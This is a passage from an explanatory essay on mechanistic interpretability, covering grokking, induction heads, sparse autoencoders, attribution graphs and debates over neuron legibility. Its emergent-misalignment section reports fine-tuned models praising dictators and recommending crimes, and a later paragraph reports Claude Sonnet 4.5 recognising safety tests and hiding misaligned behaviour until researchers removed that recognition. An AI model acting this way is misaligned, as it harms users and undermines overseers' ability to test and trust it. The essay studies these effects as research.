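Of these limits, only the role of the seed comes from the way training works. Economists can't forecast the effects of something nobody has invented either, but that doesn't make the economy unknowable in principle. The third step of the argument is therefore too strong. Developers can't forecast everything a new model will do, but they can forecast loss and many individual scores, sometimes from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. The remaining obstacles apply to forecasts made before training.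 Once a run has finished, anyone who notices an unexpected ability can look for its cause in the parameters.

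## Explaining an ability after it has appeared

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by finding the computations inside it. Researchers have used it to trace several unpredicted abilities and behaviours to causes inside the network. Their explanation of how a tiny network does addition is almost complete, but they have only partly explained a strange kind of misbehaviour in large models.

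Researchers can test all of these explanations by intervening on the proposed mechanism. They remove a component, strengthen it, or copy it in from another version of the model, and check whether the ability disappears or appears as predicted. Observation alone is not enough because a component may be active whenever a model does well at a task without contributing to it, just as a speedometer reading rises with a car's speed without causing it. Researchers should also make a similar change at a random place in the network, because disturbing a network almost anywhere can make it worse.

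### Modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock 7 + 8 = 3, because 15 is 3 more than 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. They trained the main network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

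The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs). Researchers call this late, sudden generalisation grokking. It happened with all five random seeds tested. The test loss also dropped suddenly, so an all-or-nothing score can't have created the jump.

Nobody had given the network a method for adding. Nanda and colleagues worked out from its parameters that it treats numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is 210 degrees and 8 is 240. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or three o'clock. For numbers a and b and a modulus P, the network does this in three steps:

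1. It converts a into the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/P, and does the same for b. The whole number k is a frequency: it sets how many times the numbers from 0 to P − 1 wind around the circle.
2. It combines these using the rules cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P).

A cosine is largest at zero and after every full turn, so the correct answer gets the highest score. For 7 + 8 modulo 12, the score is cos(2πk(15 − c)/12):

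| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Sum of scores with k = 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 or 6 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1.00 | −3 |

With a single frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. When waves of several frequencies are added together, they reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. The network that added modulo 113 used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

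The intervention tests matched this account's predictions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output scores made the loss much higher, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70 percent. The researchers also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network with simple formulas of sines and cosines, without changing the accuracy.

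Once they knew the frequencies, they could go back through the training run and watch the circuit form. (A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.) They used two measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output scores, and the excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five are missing. Training had three phases:

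- **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.** The network learned the training pairs by heart and did not yet use the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** The restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, so the network was relying more and more on the circuit. The ordinary training and test losses stayed flat.
- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The network lost its memorised answers, and the test loss suddenly fell.

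Weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters a little at every step, causes the cleanup. The circuit can do the job with smaller parameters than the memorised answers need, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not grok. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) adds that the memorised answers act as noise and drown out the circuit's correct ones until the cleanup. Someone who looked only at the test score would have seen no improvement for thousands of epochs while the circuit was steadily forming.

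Nanda and colleagues can explain the jump, but they say that they cannot predict when it will come. Calculating the two measures requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. The same explanation may also not fit every network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same task. But some quite different systems do use the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports late generalisation and the same trigonometric rules in a network that produces pictures of the answers.

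Multiplication modulo a prime was harder to explain, because networks that learned it seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a different and less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that researchers had been using the wrong mathematical tool. Modulo 7, for example, each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. The networks turn multiplication into addition in this way, and when the numbers are arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies matter.

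Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, points out that researchers could decode the addition network only because they knew this kind of mathematics well enough to recognise it, and that the network was a toy. The history of multiplication supports the first point, since a simple mechanism looked like a mess for a while. The second point also matters, because explaining a network that can only add modulo 113 does not refute a claim about language models.

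### Induction heads

Language models get better at predicting a text as they read more of it, which researchers call in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) linked this to a pair of attention heads in different layers. The first head gives each token information about the token before it. The second, the induction head, looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to repeat whatever came next. If "Dursleys" has already appeared in a story, the model can complete the name when its first token appears again.

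Induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and in-context learning improved in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change. Olsson and colleagues then changed the network's design so that a head could use information about the preceding token without help from another layer. With this change, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models and appeared earlier in larger ones. Removing the induction heads from small models that had only attention layers eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For large models, the researchers had only correlational evidence, which they acknowledged.

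Later interventions justified this caution. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They measured how well the models picked up a task from ten solved examples. The earlier work had instead compared the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. Learning from examples depended mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. When they removed induction heads but kept the strongest function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well as when random heads were removed instead.

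The two kinds of head are easy to confuse because a head that scores high on one measure tends to score fairly high on the other. Many function-vector heads also start out as induction heads and change during training. Yin and Steinhardt warn that such correlations can produce "illusory explanations". Induction heads still explain how models copy repeated sequences, but not most of what larger models learn from examples.

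The timing of induction heads became predictable once researchers knew what to look for. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives a formula for this timing that fits models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

### Why abilities arrive at random moments

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the cause of a jump whose timing does vary from seed to seed. Their small language models, from the Pythia family, had to repeat a string of numbers, complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and work out who receives something. For example, the next word after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary".

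A model counted as having an ability once it gave the right token the highest probability. The researchers searched each run's 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, for the first one with the ability. In the new tasks too, the point at which an ability appeared varied with the seed, and larger models acquired it earlier on average.

They then compared this first checkpoint with the one just before it. The probability of the right token had jumped, and some attention patterns had changed. An attention pattern is a set of weights that determine how much information a head takes from each earlier token. In the number task, one head that had spread its attention almost evenly now focused on the previous token, and another now focused on the token to be copied. In the sentence about Mary and John, one head that had put a lot of weight on "John" now put most of its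 weight on "Mary".

To find out whether these patterns caused the jump, the researchers used patching, which means copying internal activity from one checkpoint or run into another:

1. They gave the prompt to the later checkpoint, which had the ability, and recorded the attention pattern of every head.
2. They gave the same prompt to the earlier checkpoint but replaced one head's pattern with the recorded one. All the parameters stayed as they were in the earlier checkpoint.
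3. They measured how much the probability of the right token rose, and repeated this for every head.
4. They set aside heads that had merely started to attend more to the first token of the text, a common habit that is hard to interpret.
5. They patched up to 16 of the most influential heads at once.

Patching brought out the ability in a checkpoint that did not yet have it and closed most of the gap with the later checkpoint. Patching more heads had a stronger effect. The rest of the earlier model could therefore already use the right information, but the model lacked the attention patterns to fetch it.

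The researchers had picked the heads by their effect on the same prompt, so some success was expected. But they also tended to find the same heads with different copying prompts. In the largest models, the sets of 16 heads overlapped by 23 percent on average, compared with about 5 percent for random sets. The overlap ranged from 7 to 46 percent, so a model does not handle every copying prompt in exactly the same way.

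A second set of experiments helps explain why the patterns arrive suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues trained small networks to read 16 random bits (zeros and ones) and predict 16 new ones. Each new bit depended on whether the number of ones among three particular input bits was odd or even. A head that attends to only two of the three bits gets no information about the answer, because the third is equally likely to make the number odd or even. A partly correct pattern therefore does little to reduce the loss. The loss on each new bit stayed level for a long time and then dropped sharply, just as heads began to attend to the right inputs. Networks trained with different seeds learned the new bits in different orders and at different times.

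Here the researchers knew the correct patterns and could push the heads towards them from the start. The networks then learned smoothly and almost immediately. In a harder version, with eight relevant bits instead of three, a network with this help learned the task in under 1,000 steps, while a network without it had made almost no progress after 10,000.

Networks with more heads also learned faster, perhaps because each head has a separate chance of finding a useful pattern. A simplified calculation shows how this could produce both the randomness and the advantage of size. Suppose an ability appears once any one head finds a certain pattern, and each head has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it during every thousand steps. Over the 143,000 steps of Pythia's training, a model with 48 heads, like the one with 70 million parameters, would succeed in about 50 percent of runs. A model with 384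 heads, like the one with 410 million parameters, would succeed in more than 99 percent, and usually much earlier. Real abilities need several heads with complementary patterns, so the actual odds are more complicated.

This explanation accounts for the jump and its random timing, but it doesn't predict which seed will succeed. The researchers identified the important heads by comparing a checkpoint that had the ability with one that did not, so they needed a successful run first. They have no method for predicting from the starting parameters which heads will learn a pattern, or when.

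The explanation also covers only fairly elementary abilities in small models. For most of training, the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so an apparent jump could have been a steady rise over several hundred steps. But these are language models trained on ordinary text, and nobody could predict when their abilities would appear. Researchers still found what had changed inside the models and produced the abilities early by making that change themselves.

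### Emergent misalignment

The last case involved a surprising behaviour. Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the original 2025 experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The models then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave such answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a broader set of 48.

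The effect largely disappeared when the same flawed code was said to be for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that secure code did not produce it either. The apparent intention behind the code therefore seemed to matter, since the flaws alone were not enough.

Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports it in two GPT and two Qwen models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent.

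Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, which are patterns that each stand for something identifiable. They compared 2.1 million features of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and tested the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they named "toxic persona", is normally active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

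Adding the toxic persona pattern to the original GPT-4o's activity made it give malicious answers, and subtracting the pattern from fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, including bad ones. Strengthening a bad character is an easy way to reduce the loss on examples of bad advice, but that character also behaves badly on other topics.

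The feature also gave an early warning. Its activity rose clearly when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the ordinary test still found no misaligned answers. Those appeared when 25 percent of the examples were bad in models trained on health advice, and 75 percent in models trained on code. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a favourable case for the method, because they already knew what behaviour to look for, could detect it easily, and were comparing a model with itself after a short period of extra training.

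Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's activity between the two cases gave a small set of directions, which were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing activity along these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing an equal number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding activity along the original directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised its rate from zero to as much as 45.4 percent, while a random addition of the same size had no effect.

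These results are strong and properly controlled, but their meaning is less clear. The model with the directions removed also failed to learn the bad advice in its training examples, so Nadaf may have blocked the spread of bad behaviour or may simply have made the model unable to play a bad adviser. Removing the directions after fine-tuning got rid of only about a third of the misalignment, so other parts of the model may help to produce it. And when Nadaf fine-tuned this model on insecure code, the educational version led to at least as many misaligned answers as the ordinary one, unlike in the original experiment.

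There is some evidence that researchers could forecast the misalignment caused by fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

It is less clear whether the damage is easy to undo. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to reduce the misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.1 percent. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly quick recovery in a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, but their safe examples were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They also found that changes in the direction of the fine-tuned parameters, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment,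 did not consistently match the model's behaviour. They did not test the toxic persona feature.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an incomplete repair of GPT-4o, which had become misaligned after being trained on insecure code. The researchers then trained it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, and it gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. When they added instructions that made the questions resemble the original coding examples, the misalignment returned on two of the eight questions.

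## How much of a large model can be explained

The explanations of modular addition, copying and emergent misalignment each cover one ability or one kind of behaviour. A large language model has many more, so these few successes don't show that researchers could explain the whole model. How much they can explain also depends on whether they mean the model's parts, one behaviour or the whole model. They can read the parts if they can describe what each one responds to or contributes. They have explained a behaviour if they can name the parts that produce it and predict what will happen when someone changes them. They have explained the model only if they can do this for any behaviour, including those that nobody has noticed yet. Researchers could read every part of a model and still be unable to explain how it produces a behaviour, or they could explain one behaviour without understanding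 the whole model.

### Neurons that respond to several things

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter, adds up the results, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The output is its activation. The obvious way to interpret a network is to collect the texts or pictures that activate each neuron strongly and look for what they have in common.

Attempts to explain models one neuron at a time often failed. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In one large test, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. According to *Superposition is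 not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent.

The usual explanation was superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), also in the Transformer Circuits Thread, reports experiments with tiny networks and artificial data. These networks could represent more features than they had dimensions, provided that each feature was rarely active. Suppose that a network has two neurons and needs to represent three features. It can give each feature its own combination of activations:

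| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Korean text | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later part of the network reads a feature by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row and adding the results. If only cats are present, this gives 1 for cats and −0.5 for each of the others. The network can treat negative values as zero, so the reading is correct. If cats and cars are both present, their activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and each feature reads as only 0.5. If all three features are present, they cancel and both activations are zero. The scheme therefore works only if the features seldom occur together. A network with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions that barely interfere with one another.

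Each neuron in this example responds to at least two unrelated things, so its activation alone doesn't show which of them is present. Neurons can be polysemantic in this way even when a network has enough of them to give each feature its own. For example, if neuron 1 computes cats plus cars and neuron 2 computes cats minus cars, both neurons respond to both features.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is common, researchers need to find the features before they can study how the model uses them. Sparse autoencoders, with which OpenAI found the "toxic persona" feature, became the most popular tool for this. The researchers record the model's activity x, a list of numbers from one place in the network, on a large amount of text. They then train a second network in three steps:

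1. The encoder turns x into a longer list of feature activations, f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used autoencoders with eight times as many features as the activity had numbers. W_enc, b_pre and b_enc are parameters that training adjusts, and g is usually a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.
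2. The decoder tries to rebuild the original activity from the features: x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre.
3. In the basic version, training reduces ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σf. The first term measures how far the rebuilt activity is from the real activity. The second makes active features costly, so that only a few are active at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Many of the resulting features are much easier to label than neurons. When a rater for *Towards Monosemanticity* scored both on a 14-point scale, the median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0.

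The rebuilt activity is never exact, however, and the missing part affects the model's predictions. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimates that when a language model's activity at a single point is replaced with the output of one of the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Even a small rise in loss can correspond to a drop this large, because late improvements in loss take so much computation.

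The features also depend on the researchers' choices, such as the size of the autoencoder. In a larger autoencoder, one feature may split into several narrower ones. A general feature can also fail to activate on some cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words that start with "s" may not activate on "short" because "short" has its own feature.

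An easily labelled feature may not reflect anything the model has learned. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard statistics of the day, they found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders, and even some causal methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are still random. Researchers can guard against this by running the same analysis on an untrained network and predicting the effects of interventions before making them.

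### Tracing one answer through a large model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied these ideas to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. They wanted to know how features work together to produce an answer:

1. They trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It imitates what the model's neuron layers compute instead of rebuilding the activity at one point. Theirs had 30 million features.
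2. For each prompt, they built a replacement model in which the transcoder did the work of the neuron layers. They copied the attention patterns from the real model and added "error nodes" to make up for whatever the transcoder got wrong.
3. They calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer, and dropped those with little effect. They call the resulting diagram an attribution graph.
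4. They grouped features with related meanings by hand.
5. They suppressed or strengthened these groups in the real model and checked whether its answers changed as the graph predicted.

One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised this answer or worked it out in two steps. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well as the two steps.

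In a second example, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

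These are explained behaviours in a large commercial model. The answer "Sacramento" is particularly good evidence for the explanation, which predicted how the model would respond to an unusual change inside it. But the explanation covers only one prompt, or at most a family of similar prompts, and not all the geographical information in the model.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are successes, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample". The graphs also contain error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The method took its attention patterns from the real model, so it couldn't explain why the model attended to one earlier word and not another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added a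 way to trace attention patterns four months later.

Lindsey and colleagues' most consistent finding was that the model was very complicated, even on easy prompts. They concluded that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe its mechanisms faithfully, and their simple diagrams leave most of it out.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team includes Neel Nanda, who decoded the modular addition network. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but in December 2025 it announced that it had changed course. Its post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends choosing a practical safety problem, trying the simplest methods first, and judging methods by whether they help with a measurable task.

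One research team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, with disappointing results. The researchers had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing unwanted knowledge from models. The team had been measuring progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's internal activity, but came to see that nobody knew how a smaller error translated into better understanding.

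On Anthropic's existing safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers could repair the test even though they understood very little about the rest of the model.

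The DeepMind team also gave more general reasons why a nearly complete account seemed far out of reach:

- Features may be in superposition across several layers, not just within one.
- The errors of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away.
- When researchers disable one component, others may partly take over its work, so the experiment underestimates what the component normally does.
- Modern models write long chains of reasoning, use tools and hold long conversations, so a behaviour can depend on thousands of computations in sequence.
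- Developers can build models that are easier to interpret from the start, but nobody had found a way to do this cheaply enough for the largest models.

In the post, the team says it can't rule out full reverse-engineering with more time and investment, and it still recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. Nanda has been blunter elsewhere. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin summarised the warning this way: the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

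Some researchers disagreed with the new priorities. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team accepted that this might be true and wanted part of the field to continue basic science. The disagreement is about how researchers should spend the next ten years or so, and it leaves open whether large models can be explained in principle.

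### The claim that networks are already clean

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because of a misdiagnosis. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the view he now disputes. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

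In his main experiment, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with design improvements that are now standard, keeping the training data and model size the same. In the new version, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many types of car, rather than the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition would predict.

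In language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

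Cammarata thinks most of the remaining odd combinations arise because training extends what a neuron detects step by step. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying heavily on the percentages, which depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. The contrast with the 1.7 percent for GPT-2 is less dramatic than it looks because the models, the tools and the standard all changed.

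Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published more systematic evidence in November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, known as experts. They found that:

- Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 percent.
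- Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- When they removed a neuron and used its description to simulate its strong activations, they recovered 73 percent of the damage that a simulation could have repaired.
- With the descriptions, they could write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

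The tests involving simulation and new texts are the most convincing, because a vague description would probably fail them. It is easier to tell the passages that activate a neuron most strongly from random text, and a description such as "places in the American West" would do quite well at this for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

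A 2.9 percent rise in loss also matters. It would take Chinchilla's loss from 1.97 to 2.03, which, by the corrected scaling law, a model could reach with about a sixth of Chinchilla's computation. The comparison is rough because Qwen's training text and tokens are different, but it suggests that the weak activations together contribute a fair amount.

### Replies and further tests

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output, as well as what activates them. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone looking only at what activates this neuron would see two unrelated functions, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron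 adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. A fact is usually spread over many neurons, but most of them are recognisably related to it.

The neurons also have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped uncover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

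A more critical reply came from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It extended the test of weak activations to 23 models and asked how many neurons each model has to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number:

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
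|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. So the parts may be getting tidier while the amount someone has to read for each token keeps growing.

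Some of the apparent selectivity may also come from the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sent them similar tokens. When inneratom-ai grouped tokens by a standard statistical method instead, neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the result might differ. None of these figures test the claim that 90 percent of poles have one main function, which inneratom-ai plans to examine separately.

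In another LessWrong post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the Goodfire results came from. People want to explain models largely because models can behave unexpectedly in unusual situations, but a description that works on ordinary web pages may fail on nonsense, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, or on messages designed to get round its safety training. The post proposes tests on all three kinds of text. Until someone runs them, the evidence that most neurons are legible applies mainly to fairly ordinary text.

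### Whether an explanation carries over to another run

An explanation would be much less useful if it applied only to the model that researchers had studied. Each training run starts from random parameters, so neuron 8,079 in layer 23 of one model has no special connection with the neuron of the same number in another. But the set of features could carry over between models, and perhaps the way they work together could too.

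In an encouraging result, Arora and colleagues traced Llama 3.1 8B's answers to questions like the one about Dallas through individual neurons, without an autoencoder or a transcoder. Their program picked out 257 neurons for the Dallas question, from which they chose 23 with especially clear descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", that matched the groups in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a different company's model.

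Arora and colleagues already knew which groups to expect, so the choice of 23 neurons may have exaggerated the resemblance. Their interventions are better evidence. For every group except "state", five of the six, changing the activations altered the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron was usually enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

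Other researchers have compared whole representations instead of single circuits. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they converge on the same statistical picture of the world, even if their designs or kinds of training data differ. To measure this, researchers give two models the same inputs, treat each model's internal activity for each input as a point in space, and compare the two arrangements of points.

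Such a comparison can show similarity where there is none. Gröger and colleagues (2026) identified two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Wide networks, which have more numbers in each layer, get higher scores by chance on some measures. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so deep models are more likely to have a pair that matches well by chance. Both effects grow with model size and can make larger models appear to converge.

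Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the inputs, so that they compared one model's activity on an input with the other model's activity on an unrelated input. Any similarity that remained had to be due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement in a similar way.

After the correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger models largely disappeared on measures that compare the overall arrangement of all the points. It remained on measures that check whether each point has the same nearest neighbours in both models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the models increasingly match in which points are neighbours, but not in how far apart those points are. For example, two models might both place "wolf" next to "dog" and "coyote" but differ in how close the three are and where they lie in relation to "bank".

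Gröger and colleagues see this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, because two models with identical overall arrangements would also have identical neighbours, but the reverse is not necessarily true. They call their weaker version the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They also point out that there is no true scale of similarity to check any measure against.

Shared neighbours make it more likely that a feature found in one model has a counterpart in another. They are much weaker evidence of shared mechanisms, because two models can group inputs in the same way and then do different things with them. For example, the small models learned different rules for forming questions depending on the seed, so even a perfect explanation of one would give wrong predictions about another that had learned a different rule.

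Researchers have to test an explanation again in each new model, but they already know which groups of neurons to look for and which interventions to try. Explanations seem to carry over better to a fine-tuned model than to one trained from scratch. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuned models reuse functions their neurons acquired in the original training.

### From legible parts to an explained model

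Suppose Cammarata's estimates are right and about 3 percent of neurons are still not understood. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to account almost perfectly for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects in a set of simple sentences. About six of those would be unexplained, and researchers could study them one by one. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons to predict a single token nearly as well as usual, which would leave about 8,600 unexplained. These figures come from different models, so they indicate only the scale of the problem.

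Even the neurons that people do understand would be a problem, because there are so many. Reading 286,000 neuron descriptions for one token, at one per second, would take more than three days without sleep. The reader would then know what each neuron does but probably not why the model chose its answer. Arora and colleagues say that even their own more comprehensive circuits are too large for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group neurons and describe the groups automatically.

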